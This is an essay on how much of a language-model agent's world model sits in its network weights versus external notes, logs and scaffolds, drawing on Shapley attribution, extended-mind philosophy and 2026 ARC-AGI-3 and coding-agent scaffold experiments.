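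One such convention is the Shapley value from game theory, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953. It divides a group's winnings by giving each member the average of what it adds over every order in which the members could join. Applied to weights and notes, it averages the results of counting the weights first and counting the notes first. Ay and colleagues use a variant that also treats the pair as a separate member, which can join only after both of its parts have joined.

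| Case | Weights first | Notes first | Plain average | Ay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fact in both | Weights 1, notes 0 | Notes 1, weights 0 | ½ each | ½ each, pair 0 |
| Private code | Weights 0, notes 1 | Notes 0, weights 1 | ½ each | 0 each, pair 1 |
| A different fact in each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each, pair 0 |

The plain average gives the notes half a bit whether deleting them would do no harm or would destroy the model, a difference a developer would want to know about. The variant separates these cases, but it has no term for redundancy, so its entries for shared and separate facts differ only in size. Ay and colleagues also note that, with more than two sources, their way of averaging is not the only one with the properties they prove. Reporting both orders of counting seems better than reporting any single average.

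Researchers have used Shapley values to divide credit for an agent's performance among its components, but not to divide information. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) does this for planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, swapping default modules for test versions in every combination. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran Llama 3.1 8B with all 32 combinations of five components. The tool interface had a Shapley value of +0.177 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and +0.194 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Memory had values of −0.016 on HotpotQA, not clearly different from zero, and +0.015 on GSM8K. A planning instruction had negative values on both.

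A component's score cannot be negative if it measures information, because adding a notes file cannot reduce the information an agent's parts jointly carry. Adding the file can still make the agent play worse, for instance by distracting the network, so a negative performance score is not evidence that a component lacked useful information.

The network itself gets no score in Liu's experiment because it is present in all 32 combinations. Scoring it would not help much in showing where the agent's predictions come from. If an agent's network wins 10% of games alone and 30% with a notes file, and the file wins none without a network, the Shapley value gives the network 20 of the 30 percentage points and the notes 10. Much of the network's credit comes from the agent being unable to play without it, which would be equally true if every prediction came from the notes.

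### Holding a model and being able to build one

A network holds a model of an environment if its weights already determine the predictions. It can build one if the system it belongs to comes to hold a model after enough play. Weights that predate a game contain no information about which game it is, but some networks will still learn the rules far faster than others.

Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn. Research on it gives a precise example of how a model can be divided among a system's parts. In the recurrent networks of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), the weights $w$ define one rule for updating an internal state, $s_t = g_w(x_t, s_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the latest input, and another for turning the state into an output. The weights stay fixed while the state changes, and together they amount to a learning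 algorithm. The state needs to keep only a summary of past experience that retains everything relevant to the task, which Ortega, Wang and colleagues call sufficient statistics in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019).

Two counts are enough to model the unreliable key. If it has worked on 14 of 20 presses, and every probability was equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the probability that it works is $(14+1)/(20+2)$, or about 0.68. The same formula applies in every room, with different counts. In a language-model agent, the counts could be in the context or a notes file and the formula in the weights. Such a network can build a model of any of these rooms from that room's counts, although its weights don't contain a model of any particular room.

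Weights also contain expectations about which environments are likely. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which a fully trained network weighs each possible task $\tau$ by how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits the context $x$ so far:

$$P(\tau \mid x) \propto P(x \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

The weights supply the prior $P(\tau)$, and play supplies the evidence.

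A worked example shows how the two add up. Let a game's rules consist of the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether walls block movement and whether yellow removes them. That allows $2^{20}$ rule sets, or about a million, and picking one out with no expectations at all takes 20 bits. Now let the network's weights give the true rule set a probability of $2^{-6}$, or 1 in 64, before play starts. The weights have then supplied

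$$\log_2 \frac{2^{-6}}{2^{-20}} = 14 \text{ bits}$$

and play has to supply the other 6. If the network is certain of 14 answers and undecided on 6, then six well-chosen experiments, each settling one question, will finish the job. A network with no expectations would need 20.

These 14 bits measure how well the probabilities given by the weights fit this particular game, compared with treating all rule sets as equally likely. They differ from $I(P; W)$, which is zero for any game that someone chose after training without regard to the weights. They can also be negative. If a game breaks the usual conventions and the weights give its rules a probability of $2^{-26}$, the weights supply −6 bits and play has to supply 26.

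The 14 bits also don't determine how well the network would play by itself. A network that is undecided on six of the 20 questions has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all the rules correctly. Another network might put 81% on the correct answer to each question. This also gives the true rule set a probability of about $2^{-6}$, but the network would get every rule right by choosing the answer it rates most likely for each question.

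The order of counting matters here too. Early on, the log of play might settle only the six open questions, so the weights and the log carry different facts. After a long game, the log might settle all 20. Counting the log first would then credit it with 20 bits and the weights with none, even though the weights sped up the early levels.

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, directly compared putting a robot's experience into a model's weights with keeping it in a store. The language model Gemma 4 31B moved a simulated arm towards a cube, using a store of lessons and pictures from its earlier attempts. Tu then fine-tuned copies of the model on records of this behaviour. A copy trained on the model's reasoning and the gist of the lessons did only 1 percentage point better than one trained on the actions alone. Attaching the store to one of the fine-tuned copies raised its success rate by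 34 percentage points, and the original model with the store succeeded 48% of the time.

According to Tu, fine-tuning moved an average correction into the weights, which the arm then applied everywhere, while corrections for particular situations had to come from the store. The 1-point result is weak evidence by itself because the test was too small to detect the smallest effect Tu had set out to find. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that memory can move into weights but did not treat it as refuted. On a harder task, the store's advantage shrank to 6 points, which could be chance. The lessons are also closer to advice than to predictions of what the arm will do. Still, the 48% result suggests that the original weights could already use such a store.

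Ashok and colleagues got the opposite ranking, with fine-tuned world models leading to more reward than retrieval in 15 of 20 combinations of environment and language model. This may be because their models learned to predict the next observation, while Tu's learned to imitate behaviour. Ashok's best system combined weights fine-tuned for the environment's core dynamics with a maintained store it could consult, and it came first in 17 of the 20 combinations. On average it earned 77% of the reward available with the real environment, compared with 60% for the next-best method.

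### What a test of the bare network can establish

The whole system's competence doesn't show how much of the world model is in the network, so the next step is to test the network alone. Passing and failing have different implications, and this asymmetry is derived from the theorem rather than taken from a separate published result.

The tester removes the files and tools and gives the network only fixed instructions, the question and the opening frame. If the network meets the competence condition for all the goals in the proof, the theorem applies to the network as the whole agent. The weights must then contain the model, because nothing else in the set-up depends on the room.

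A network that fails may still contain a world model, because the failure could come from bad planning. Richens and colleagues point out that probing, which looks for information in the network's internal activity, may then find the model when their procedure does not. For example, a network whose weights contain the 0.7 would fail if it could not work out the chance of at most 7 moves in ten, but would pass with a calculator. The calculator contains nothing about the room, so the model was already in the weights.

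A better version of the test removes only the parts that could differ from one possible room to another, such as notes, logs and live copies. It keeps the parts that would be the same in every room, such as a calculator or a general-purpose planner. If the agent still passes, the weights must carry the model, because nothing else left could. The file agent would fail without its file, and the network agent would pass. Failure would still not prove that the weights lack a model, but poor arithmetic would be a less likely cause.

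If the game is new, a network with an empty context can only guess, so the tester can supply a log of earlier play. If the network then passes the test, this shows that the weights and the log together contain the model, and that the network can use a log to make good decisions without notes or a planner. It does not show that the weights alone contain anything about the game.

### A network that only proposes the next step

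In some systems, an outside planner breaks the goal into steps, and the network only proposes a key for each. Richens and colleagues' theorem about immediate goals seems to imply that such a network doesn't need a model, and their proof shows the limits of that implication.

The proof starts from a table that lists, for every state and every set of acceptable next states, the key most likely to succeed. An agent with this table is perfect at next-step goals. In an environment where all keys have the same effect, every key is equally good, so any table is correct whatever the transition probabilities are. The table therefore puts no limit on any single transition probability.

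This does not prove that the table contains no information. If the right key moves the block right 70% of the time and the left key 20% in one room, and these rates are swapped in another, the best key differs between the rooms, so the table identifies the room. But if the right key works 70% of the time in one room and 30% in the other, and no other key ever moves the block right, the table is the same for both rooms and cannot distinguish them. A network that receives only next-step goals can therefore do its job perfectly without the number needed to answer the ten-visit questions. This comparison is derived from the published proof.

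The exemption depends on the goals the network receives, not on how many keys it outputs, since the questioner in the main theorem also records only one key per question. If the planner passes on the whole ten-visit question and asks for just the first key, a network that answers well for every $k$ must encode the 0.7. The network's own answers have to be good, because if the planner corrects its mistakes, the system's success is not evidence about the network.

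A network that proposes several candidates needs even less information. It can list both up and down for every question and leave the choice to the planner, so its proposals contain no information about the key. The frozen model in Ashok and colleagues' systems also rates the predicted results. Those ratings may carry some information about the environment, even though the one-step predictions come from elsewhere, because how good a half-finished position is depends on what can still happen from there.

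If a system like this answers the ten-visit questions well but its network stores only the table of best next keys, the planner has to get the 0.7 from somewhere else, such as its own code, a file or a live copy of the room.

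## Arguments over whether outside memory belongs to the agent

An agent's planner may read the key's reliability, 0.7, from a file. If the file is part of the agent, one can say that the agent knows how reliable the key is; otherwise, it only knows where to look. The necessity theorem can't settle whether the file is part of the agent, because the theorem applies to whatever one decides to call the agent. Philosophers have argued over the same question since the 1990s, mostly about people who use notebooks, and some of their arguments work better for people than for language models.

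### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga presumably believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides him in the same way. A physical duplicate of Otto who had written "51st Street" by mistake would walk there instead, although nothing inside his body differed from Otto's.

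Clark and Chalmers reject the view that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and finds out where the museum is when he reads it. They reply that this adds a needless step to the explanation of almost everything Otto does, since nobody explains Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about what is in her memory.

They also claim that a process outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it thinking inside the head. Their example is Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen just to see whether it will fit. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who made these estimates, call this an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.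 Trying a key in a live copy of a game is another example.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every notebook. They list four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past. They are unsure about the fourth, since people may acquire some ordinary beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. An agent's tools meet these conditions to different degrees, depending on how the scaffold works:

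| Condition | Notes file | Search engine | Code sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely acts without it | Yes, if the scaffold loads it into every context | Usually not, since the network often answers without searching | Only if the agent runs its program before every move |
| Easy access | Yes, while the file is short | Only if the network finds the right query | Yes, once a working program exists |
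| Automatic trust | Usually, unless the agent checks its notes against new frames | Doubtful, because strangers wrote the pages and may disagree | Yes for a tested program, no for a draft |
| Accepted in the past | Yes for the network's own notes, no for the scaffold author's | No | Yes for the program, no for each prediction it makes |

Clark and Chalmers expected that, for most people, the internet would fail several of the tests for counting as part of the mind, but they thought some files on a person's own computer might pass. For language-model agents, a notes file that the scaffold always loads is the closest match to Otto's notebook.

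Rodionov's agent tests its program before relying on it, while a careless agent might rely on its notes without checking them. Oddly, the condition of automatic trust gives the careless agent's notes the better claim to be part of its mind. Clark and Chalmers could answer that once the program has passed its tests, it can guide the agent's moves as automatically as Otto's notebook guides him.

A sandbox with no program in it contains no information about the game. Like the Tetris button or a pencil and paper, it could be part of the agent's reasoning, but it holds nothing that could count as one of the agent's beliefs.

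Clark and Chalmers also consider the objection that a mind consists only of what a person can take anywhere. They answer that what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed, and that even a brain temporarily loses abilities when its owner is asleep or drunk. They grant that the portable part is interesting in its own right. It is more interesting for language models than for Otto, because developers regularly move a network from one scaffold to another, while Otto keeps both his brain and his notebook.

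### Influence and membership

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that a notebook is part of a person's mind because the two are coupled, meaning that they interact in some dependable way. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. The paper opens with a joke about it, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerve cells, for instance, release chemicals that make a muscle contract, but they are not part of the muscle.

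Adams and Aizawa argue that whether a process is cognitive depends on the nature of the process itself. They propose that it must involve some non-derived content, meaning states that represent things without relying on social convention. The written word "wall" refers to walls because English speakers use it that way, but they think a thought about a wall gets its meaning from natural facts about the thinker and the world. Otto's notebook contains only conventional signs. They add that brains and tools process information on different principles, and that tools work in too many unrelated ways for one science to cover them all. They say current evidence supports their view, but allow that minds could in principle extend beyond the brain.

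In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark points out that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, but it belongs to a system that does. He and Chalmers meant their conditions to show when a thing belongs to such a system, and never claimed that the thing thinks by itself. Clark also imagines Martians who can store exact images of text and interpret them later. We would surely count those images as part of a Martian's memory, although they are only pictures of conventional writing. If so, the conventional writing in Otto's notebook is no reason to exclude the notebook from his memory.

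The warning about coupling also applies to language-model agents. If deleting a notes file makes an agent play worse, the file influenced its play, but the electricity supply did too, and that doesn't make it part of the agent. The proposal about content is much harder to apply. Adams and Aizawa contrast a natural brain with manufactured tools, whereas a network and its notes file are both artifacts, and the network learned largely from conventional text. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) quotes Adams and Aizawa's admission that it remains unclear which objects have non-derived content. If networks have none, neither the network nor the whole system is a mind by this standard. If they have some, Clark's Martian example becomes relevant again. Until someone settles this question, we can't use the proposal to decide whether the agent is the network alone or the whole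 system.

### Using a tool without absorbing it

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends embedded cognition, the view that Otto depends heavily on his notebook but that the notebook is not part of his mind. He thinks it explains the same facts as the extended mind view while requiring less revision of what we already believe.

One of his arguments concerns directory assistance, the telephone service that gives out people's numbers. Otto can always call it and easily get a number, and he trusts the operator. The first three conditions would therefore imply that Otto already believes the correct number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. They would also imply that an agent with a dependable search engine believes the contents of every page it could find.

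The fourth condition avoids this result, since Otto never consciously accepted all those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens inside Otto's head, so this condition treats the inside of the head as special. Rupert argues that it is then more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook. He also considers a weaker requirement, under which Otto need only have caused the record to exist. Someone could meet it by creating an enormous database with one keystroke. A language-model agent can do much the same by downloading a folder of files it never opens.

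Rupert's other main argument draws on memory research. In one type of experiment, people memorize a list of married couples, then hear that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists down doesn't have this problem. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they invent a connecting sentence themselves, but a sentence in a notebook is equally easy to look up whoever invented it. Psychologists study memory largely to explain patterns like these, so Rupert concludes that internal memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing.

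Tu found that fine-tuning and an outside store gave the robot arm different kinds of correction. This gives Rupert's side a similar reason to treat a language-model agent's weights and files as different kinds of storage.

Defenders of the extended mind answer that two things can differ in detail and still do the same job at a more general level. Kaplan objects that there is no agreed way to choose that level. For predictive world models, though, the definition sets the level, because it doesn't depend on how information is stored or lost. So even if Rupert is right that a notes file isn't memory in the sense psychologists care about, the file could still contain the system's world model.

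### Testing for parts by intervention

Kaplan hopes to settle the boundary by experiment. He uses a criterion called mutual manipulability from the philosopher Carl Craver, who based it on how neuroscientists decide which parts of the brain are involved in a task. Something counts as part of a mechanism if changing that part changes how the mechanism performs, and activating the mechanism changes the part.

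In the 1960s, for example, researchers vibrated the skin of monkeys and found neurons that fired in time with the vibration. Thirty years later, another group had monkeys compare the frequencies of two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with direct electrical stimulation of those neurons. The monkeys did as well as before. Together, the experiments showed that the task and the neurons affect each other.

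Requiring influence in both directions excludes background conditions such as gravity. Changing the strength of gravity alters how people reach for a target, but their reaching doesn't alter gravity. Otto's notebook meets this requirement, at least provisionally. If someone changes the address in it to 56th Street, Otto goes to 56th Street, and if Otto has to remember something new, he writes it there.

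In the grid game with the yellow cell, the agent's notes file also passes the test. Changing "five moves" to "three moves" in the file would affect when the agent heads for the exit, and playing the game adds lines to the file. The result is less clear for a file of hints that the agent can read but not edit. Changing the hints would affect the agent's moves, but playing never changes the hints, so they look like background, as gravity does. However, playing doesn't change the network's weights either. One could answer that playing changes the network's internal activity, but reading the hints file is also an activity that playing sets off. The result therefore depends on what one chooses to measure. Kaplan says that passing the test is enough to make something a part, but that failing it doesn't prove that something isn't a part.

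The mutual manipulability criterion also seems to count too much as part of the agent. Moving the exit in a game changes the agent's moves, and the agent's play changes the state of the game, so the game would be part of the agent. Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, concludes that the criterion cannot by itself decide whether cognition extends. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* defends the criterion by arguing that when things continuously affect each other, a cause can also be a constituent. That would answer Adams and Aizawa's general objection, but it wouldn't clearly exclude the game, because the game and the agent affect each other at every turn.

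Kaplan also discusses an older criterion, proposed by Herbert Simon, which puts the boundary of a system where interactions become weaker. The philosopher John Haugeland used it to argue that brain, body and surroundings form a single system, since millions of nerve fibres connect the brain to the body. In a language-model agent, the same criterion favours drawing the boundary around the network, because billions of numbers take part in each step of its computation, while only text passes between it and a notes file. Kaplan objects that strong interaction doesn't distinguish a part of a system from a background condition. For example, a toaster depends completely on electric current, but the generator is not part of the toaster.

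### The Chinese Room

The dispute so far has been about where a mind ends, but *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) asks whether running a program could ever be enough for understanding. Searle's target was a program that answered questions about simple stories. If told that a man had stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, the program could infer that he hadn't eaten it.

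Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for which symbols to hand back when he receives others. The rules identify symbols only by their shape. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same program would understand no more than he does.

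According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and the symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system wouldn't understand it either, because everything in the system is in the man.

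Some defenders of the systems reply say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that the supposed Chinese subsystem doesn't know that the stories are about hamburgers. He also thinks the reply is circular, since the only evidence that the subsystem understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers. His own inference is also open to question, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. The man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't by itself prove that nothing inside him understands it.

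For an agent that plays the grid game from its notes, the network corresponds to the man in Searle's Chinese room and the notes to the rulebook. Searle would say that neither the network nor the whole system understands the game, and that moving the notes into the weights wouldn't change this. But it would change where the world model is. Once the man memorizes the rules, he can answer the questions without the rulebook, because he now carries the information that was previously only in the book. One can therefore accept Searle's view of understanding and still want to know how much of the predictive information is in the network.

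### The world as its own model

Brooks suggested leaving the information in the world. Rupert cites him as drawing radical conclusions from embedded cognition about how little needs to go on inside an agent. In Rupert's example of the general idea, someone who wants to speak to the only other person in a room can just look for something that moves, without needing a detailed mental picture of the room. Similarly, an agent playing the grid game doesn't have to remember where its block is, because every frame shows it.

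Consulting the world works only when the relevant information is visible before the agent has to act. To find out what an untried key does, the agent has to press it, and sometimes, as in the ten-visit questions, the first press already counts. An agent that has to act well on first exposure must therefore have the information beforehand.

This reply to Brooks is sound, but it doesn't show that the information has to be inside the network, since notes from an earlier session would work just as well.

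Martin (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, argues that the environment can serve as memory for a reinforcement learning agent, and reports evidence from spatial tasks. Martin adds that the agent doesn't have to create this memory intentionally. For example, an agent that leaves doors open behind it can later see which rooms it has visited. Such a record reduces what the agent has to remember, but isn't enough by itself to predict what an untried action will do.

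### What depends on where the boundary goes

Suppose a network finds the right moves in the grid game only after reading the line "yellow removes the grey wall for five moves" in its notes file. If the agent routinely consults the file, Clark and Chalmers could say that it believed the rule before the scaffold loaded the file. On Rupert's view, the file is a tool the agent uses to find out the rule. Adams and Aizawa would say that influencing the agent's moves doesn't make the file part of the agent's mind. Searle would deny that the system understands anything.

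People who disagree about whether a memory file is part of an agent could still agree on what the agent would do if someone deleted the file. They would differ only in how they describe the deletion, for example as the agent forgetting something or as the agent losing a reference book. For people, the description can matter morally. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

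The boundary also determines what a claim about "the agent" refers to, so an argument can go wrong if the boundary moves partway through. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott argues that a language model combined with a Python interpreter is no longer just a language model. He is concerned with theories about where abilities come from. If a bare language model passes tests of reasoning about what other people think, that is some evidence that exposure to language is enough to acquire the ability, but passing only with a separate working memory attached supports a different theory. A researcher who tests the combination and then draws conclusions about the model alone has moved the boundary without saying so.

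Either boundary is workable if the researcher keeps to it, but neither one shows how well the network would have played without its files.

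## Experiments that keep the network and change the scaffold

If two agents share a network and one does better, the difference comes from their scaffolds or from chance. In 2026, several research groups and companies compared such agents. In unfamiliar games, changing the scaffold raised some networks' scores from poor to nearly perfect. In coding tasks, it usually changed the success rate by only a few percentage points, though the differences were much larger on some benchmarks.

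### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

The largest changes appear on *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark whose games had to be new and have no stated rules. The designers tested whether two games were too alike by asking whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so an agent has to learn each game's rules by playing.

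The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left\{\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,\; 1.15\right\}$$

The baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level the first time they saw the game. An agent that needs twice as many actions scores 25% on that level. Later levels weigh more, and in a five-level game the last one counts for a third of the game's score. The score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the overall score is the average over games.

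Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent loses no points by reasoning, reading its notes or running a program between moves. It does lose points if it forgets a rule and has to use moves to find it again. If people need 30 moves for a late level of the grid game, an agent that plays just as well but spends 10 extra moves rediscovering the five-move rule scores 56% on that level instead of 100%. Later levels also build on rules from earlier ones, so the benchmark is good for comparing what different scaffolds preserve.

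The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing networks that run on other companies' servers, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The official leaderboard uses the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported scores on the public games, which are easier and open to anyone to study before building a scaffold.

A scaffold designed around a few games can help a model in some games and not at all in others. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one of the researchers' scaffolds. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the scaffold.

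### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds on the semi-private games. In the Standard harness, the network keeps only what it writes as notes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the network's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize ran both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the network reasons before it acts.

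| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

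ARC Prize's headline comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each column, so it mixes two effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. This may be because a network without its earlier reasoning has to work out much of the game again before each move, so it benefits from more time to think. But the Provider Adapter still led by more than 60 points even with reasoning turned off (the bottom row), when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of its advantage at that setting presumably came from the rest of the conversation it carried forward, such as earlier frames, moves and replies.

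The weights were the same in both columns, so a developer who saw only the Standard results would have underestimated what this network can do with an unfamiliar game. A score of 62.7% is still far too high for a system that carries no information from one move to the next, so Astra's own notes, which a later section examines, evidently preserved a good deal.

### OpenAI's test of two settings

OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an earlier network, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) begins with the network's surprisingly low official score of 7.8%. The researchers looked through its attempts and traced much of the confusion to the official scaffold.

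That scaffold discarded the network's hidden reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold dropped the oldest messages. At one character per cell, a frame takes 4,096 characters, so at most about 42 frames would fit. In the grid game, the history might show that the network once waited beside a wall but not why, and the scaffold might later drop the frames that showed the wall returning.

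OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens (the units of text that a network reads and writes). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The post describes benefits from each setting but gives a score only for the two together, so their separate contributions are unknown. OpenAI trains its networks with their reasoning retained, so the official scaffold not only removed information but also put the network in a situation unlike its training, which may explain some of the lost points. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if the settings and costs are clear.

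Retained reasoning and compaction did not make GPT-5.6 Sol a strong player. With the same two kinds of help, Astra scored above 96% on harder games at every effort setting. Keeping earlier work helps only to the extent that the network can produce useful work and use it later.

### Programs and logs

Other scaffolds let the agent keep its work outside the conversation. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Schema, in which the agent writes and maintains a simulator, a function that takes a grid and an action and returns the predicted next grid. A tool tests the function, and the agent then plans by breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on until one reaches the goal.

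Schema scored 99.0% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. That figure counts the better of up to two attempts at each game, which raises the score of any system with variable results. If an agent completes a game perfectly half the time and otherwise scores zero, it averages 50% with one attempt and 75% with the better of two. Repeating only the games that went badly gives the same 75% for less money. The runs counted in Schema's score cost $6,447, not including the discarded attempts.

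No published score is a proper baseline for this result. Karten reports that Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5% on the official leaderboard by the end of June 2026, but that score came from one network playing harder games with a limit on its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol allows a closer comparison. The forum user westurner quotes a statement in which Schema's makers claim 95.35% for it, against OpenAI's 38.3% on the same public games. The two scaffolds may still have had different action limits and numbers of attempts.

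NVIDIA (2026) reports that Agentic Variation Operators (AVO) with Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games. NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up programs for graphics processors, and changed only the tools and the evaluation for the games. The main agent inspects, plans and tests changes using persistent memory. A supervisor monitors the main agent and can step in when it stalls.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler arrangement, also with Opus 5. The scaffold writes the current board to one file and appends it to a log of the game in another. The agent searches this log, writes scripts to analyse it and saves its next moves in a third file. It wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The published code creates a new agent each time it requests a plan, so information about earlier play has to reach the network mainly through the files.

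NVIDIA and Strands Agents both compare their results with a score of about 30% for Opus 5, which matches the network's official score on the semi-private games. The rise from 30% to 100% therefore reflects both a better scaffold and easier games, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

Strands took its log from PRO-LONG, which Fox and colleagues developed and tested in a better-controlled experiment. They gave the same coding agent the same public games with and without a complete log. Both versions could run code and write their own notes, and had 500 actions per game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 24.0% without the log and 41.2% with it over five runs. Across three networks, the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points.

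The scores below are all from the public games.

| Network | Scaffold | What it keeps outside the weights | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Recent moves, brief notes | 13.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's two settings | Reasoning, compacted history | 38.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Coding agent | Its own notes and programs | 24.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | PRO-LONG, 500 actions | Complete log, its own programs | 41.2% | – |
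| Fable 5 | PRO-LONG, 2,000 actions | Complete log, its own programs | 94.6% | $1,500 |
| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Schema, up to 3,000 actions | Simulator program | 99.0%, better of up to two attempts | $6,447 for the attempts kept |
| Opus 5 | AVO | Persistent memory | 100% | – |
| Opus 5 | Strands | Complete log, scripts | 99.95% | – |

### Different stores, similar scores

No single form of outside memory seems necessary for a high score. Retained reasoning, a simulator program and a searchable log have each supported a score of around 99%. Astra apparently reached that level without a workspace for writing programs, since ARC Prize gives networks no tools in its official tests. The Strands agent reached it while starting a new conversation for every plan.

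Scores near 100% are little use for ranking the forms, however, because the games leave no room for one to do better than another. Mid-range scores are more informative, and they are also close. When Fox and colleagues rescored other groups' runs under a 500-action limit, Rodionov's executable-model agent reached 45.1% with GPT-5.5, about four points above PRO-LONG. With Opus 4.6, PRO-LONG scored 42.4% and Arcgentica 39.0%. Arcgentica divides the work among an orchestrator and four assistants that share a database of hypotheses and findings.

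The forms also overlap. PRO-LONG doesn't require a simulator, but its agents often write one. In one game, the agent controls two blocks in a maze. It wrote a function for how both blocks move, extended it as later levels added switches, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. A complete log provides the data for writing such a program, but it records only the results of moves the agent has already made. The network or a program has to use those records to predict the results of new moves.

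Losing earlier work does much less harm when the agent can recover it from another store. Fox and colleagues wiped the agent's workspace after every call to the network, deleting its notes and programs. The version without a log dropped from 24.0% to 19.9%. The version with a log went from 41.2% to 40.7%, well within the variation between runs. They also started compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, and again only the version without the log did worse. The log and the notes therefore carried partly redundant information.

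The knowledge in an outside store can come from a different network. Bedi (2026) reports that an agent using Google's small Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games by learning from manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written. Those manuals, based on the GPT-5.6 agent's play, supplied much of the system's knowledge of each game's rules.

### Coding agents

The effect of swapping scaffolds on coding success rates is often hard to distinguish from chance. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two networks in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in one scaffold and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in one and 46% in the others. Each task is worth two percentage points and each combination ran once, so even the 8-point gap could be due to chance. Token use differed far more, with one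 scaffold using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

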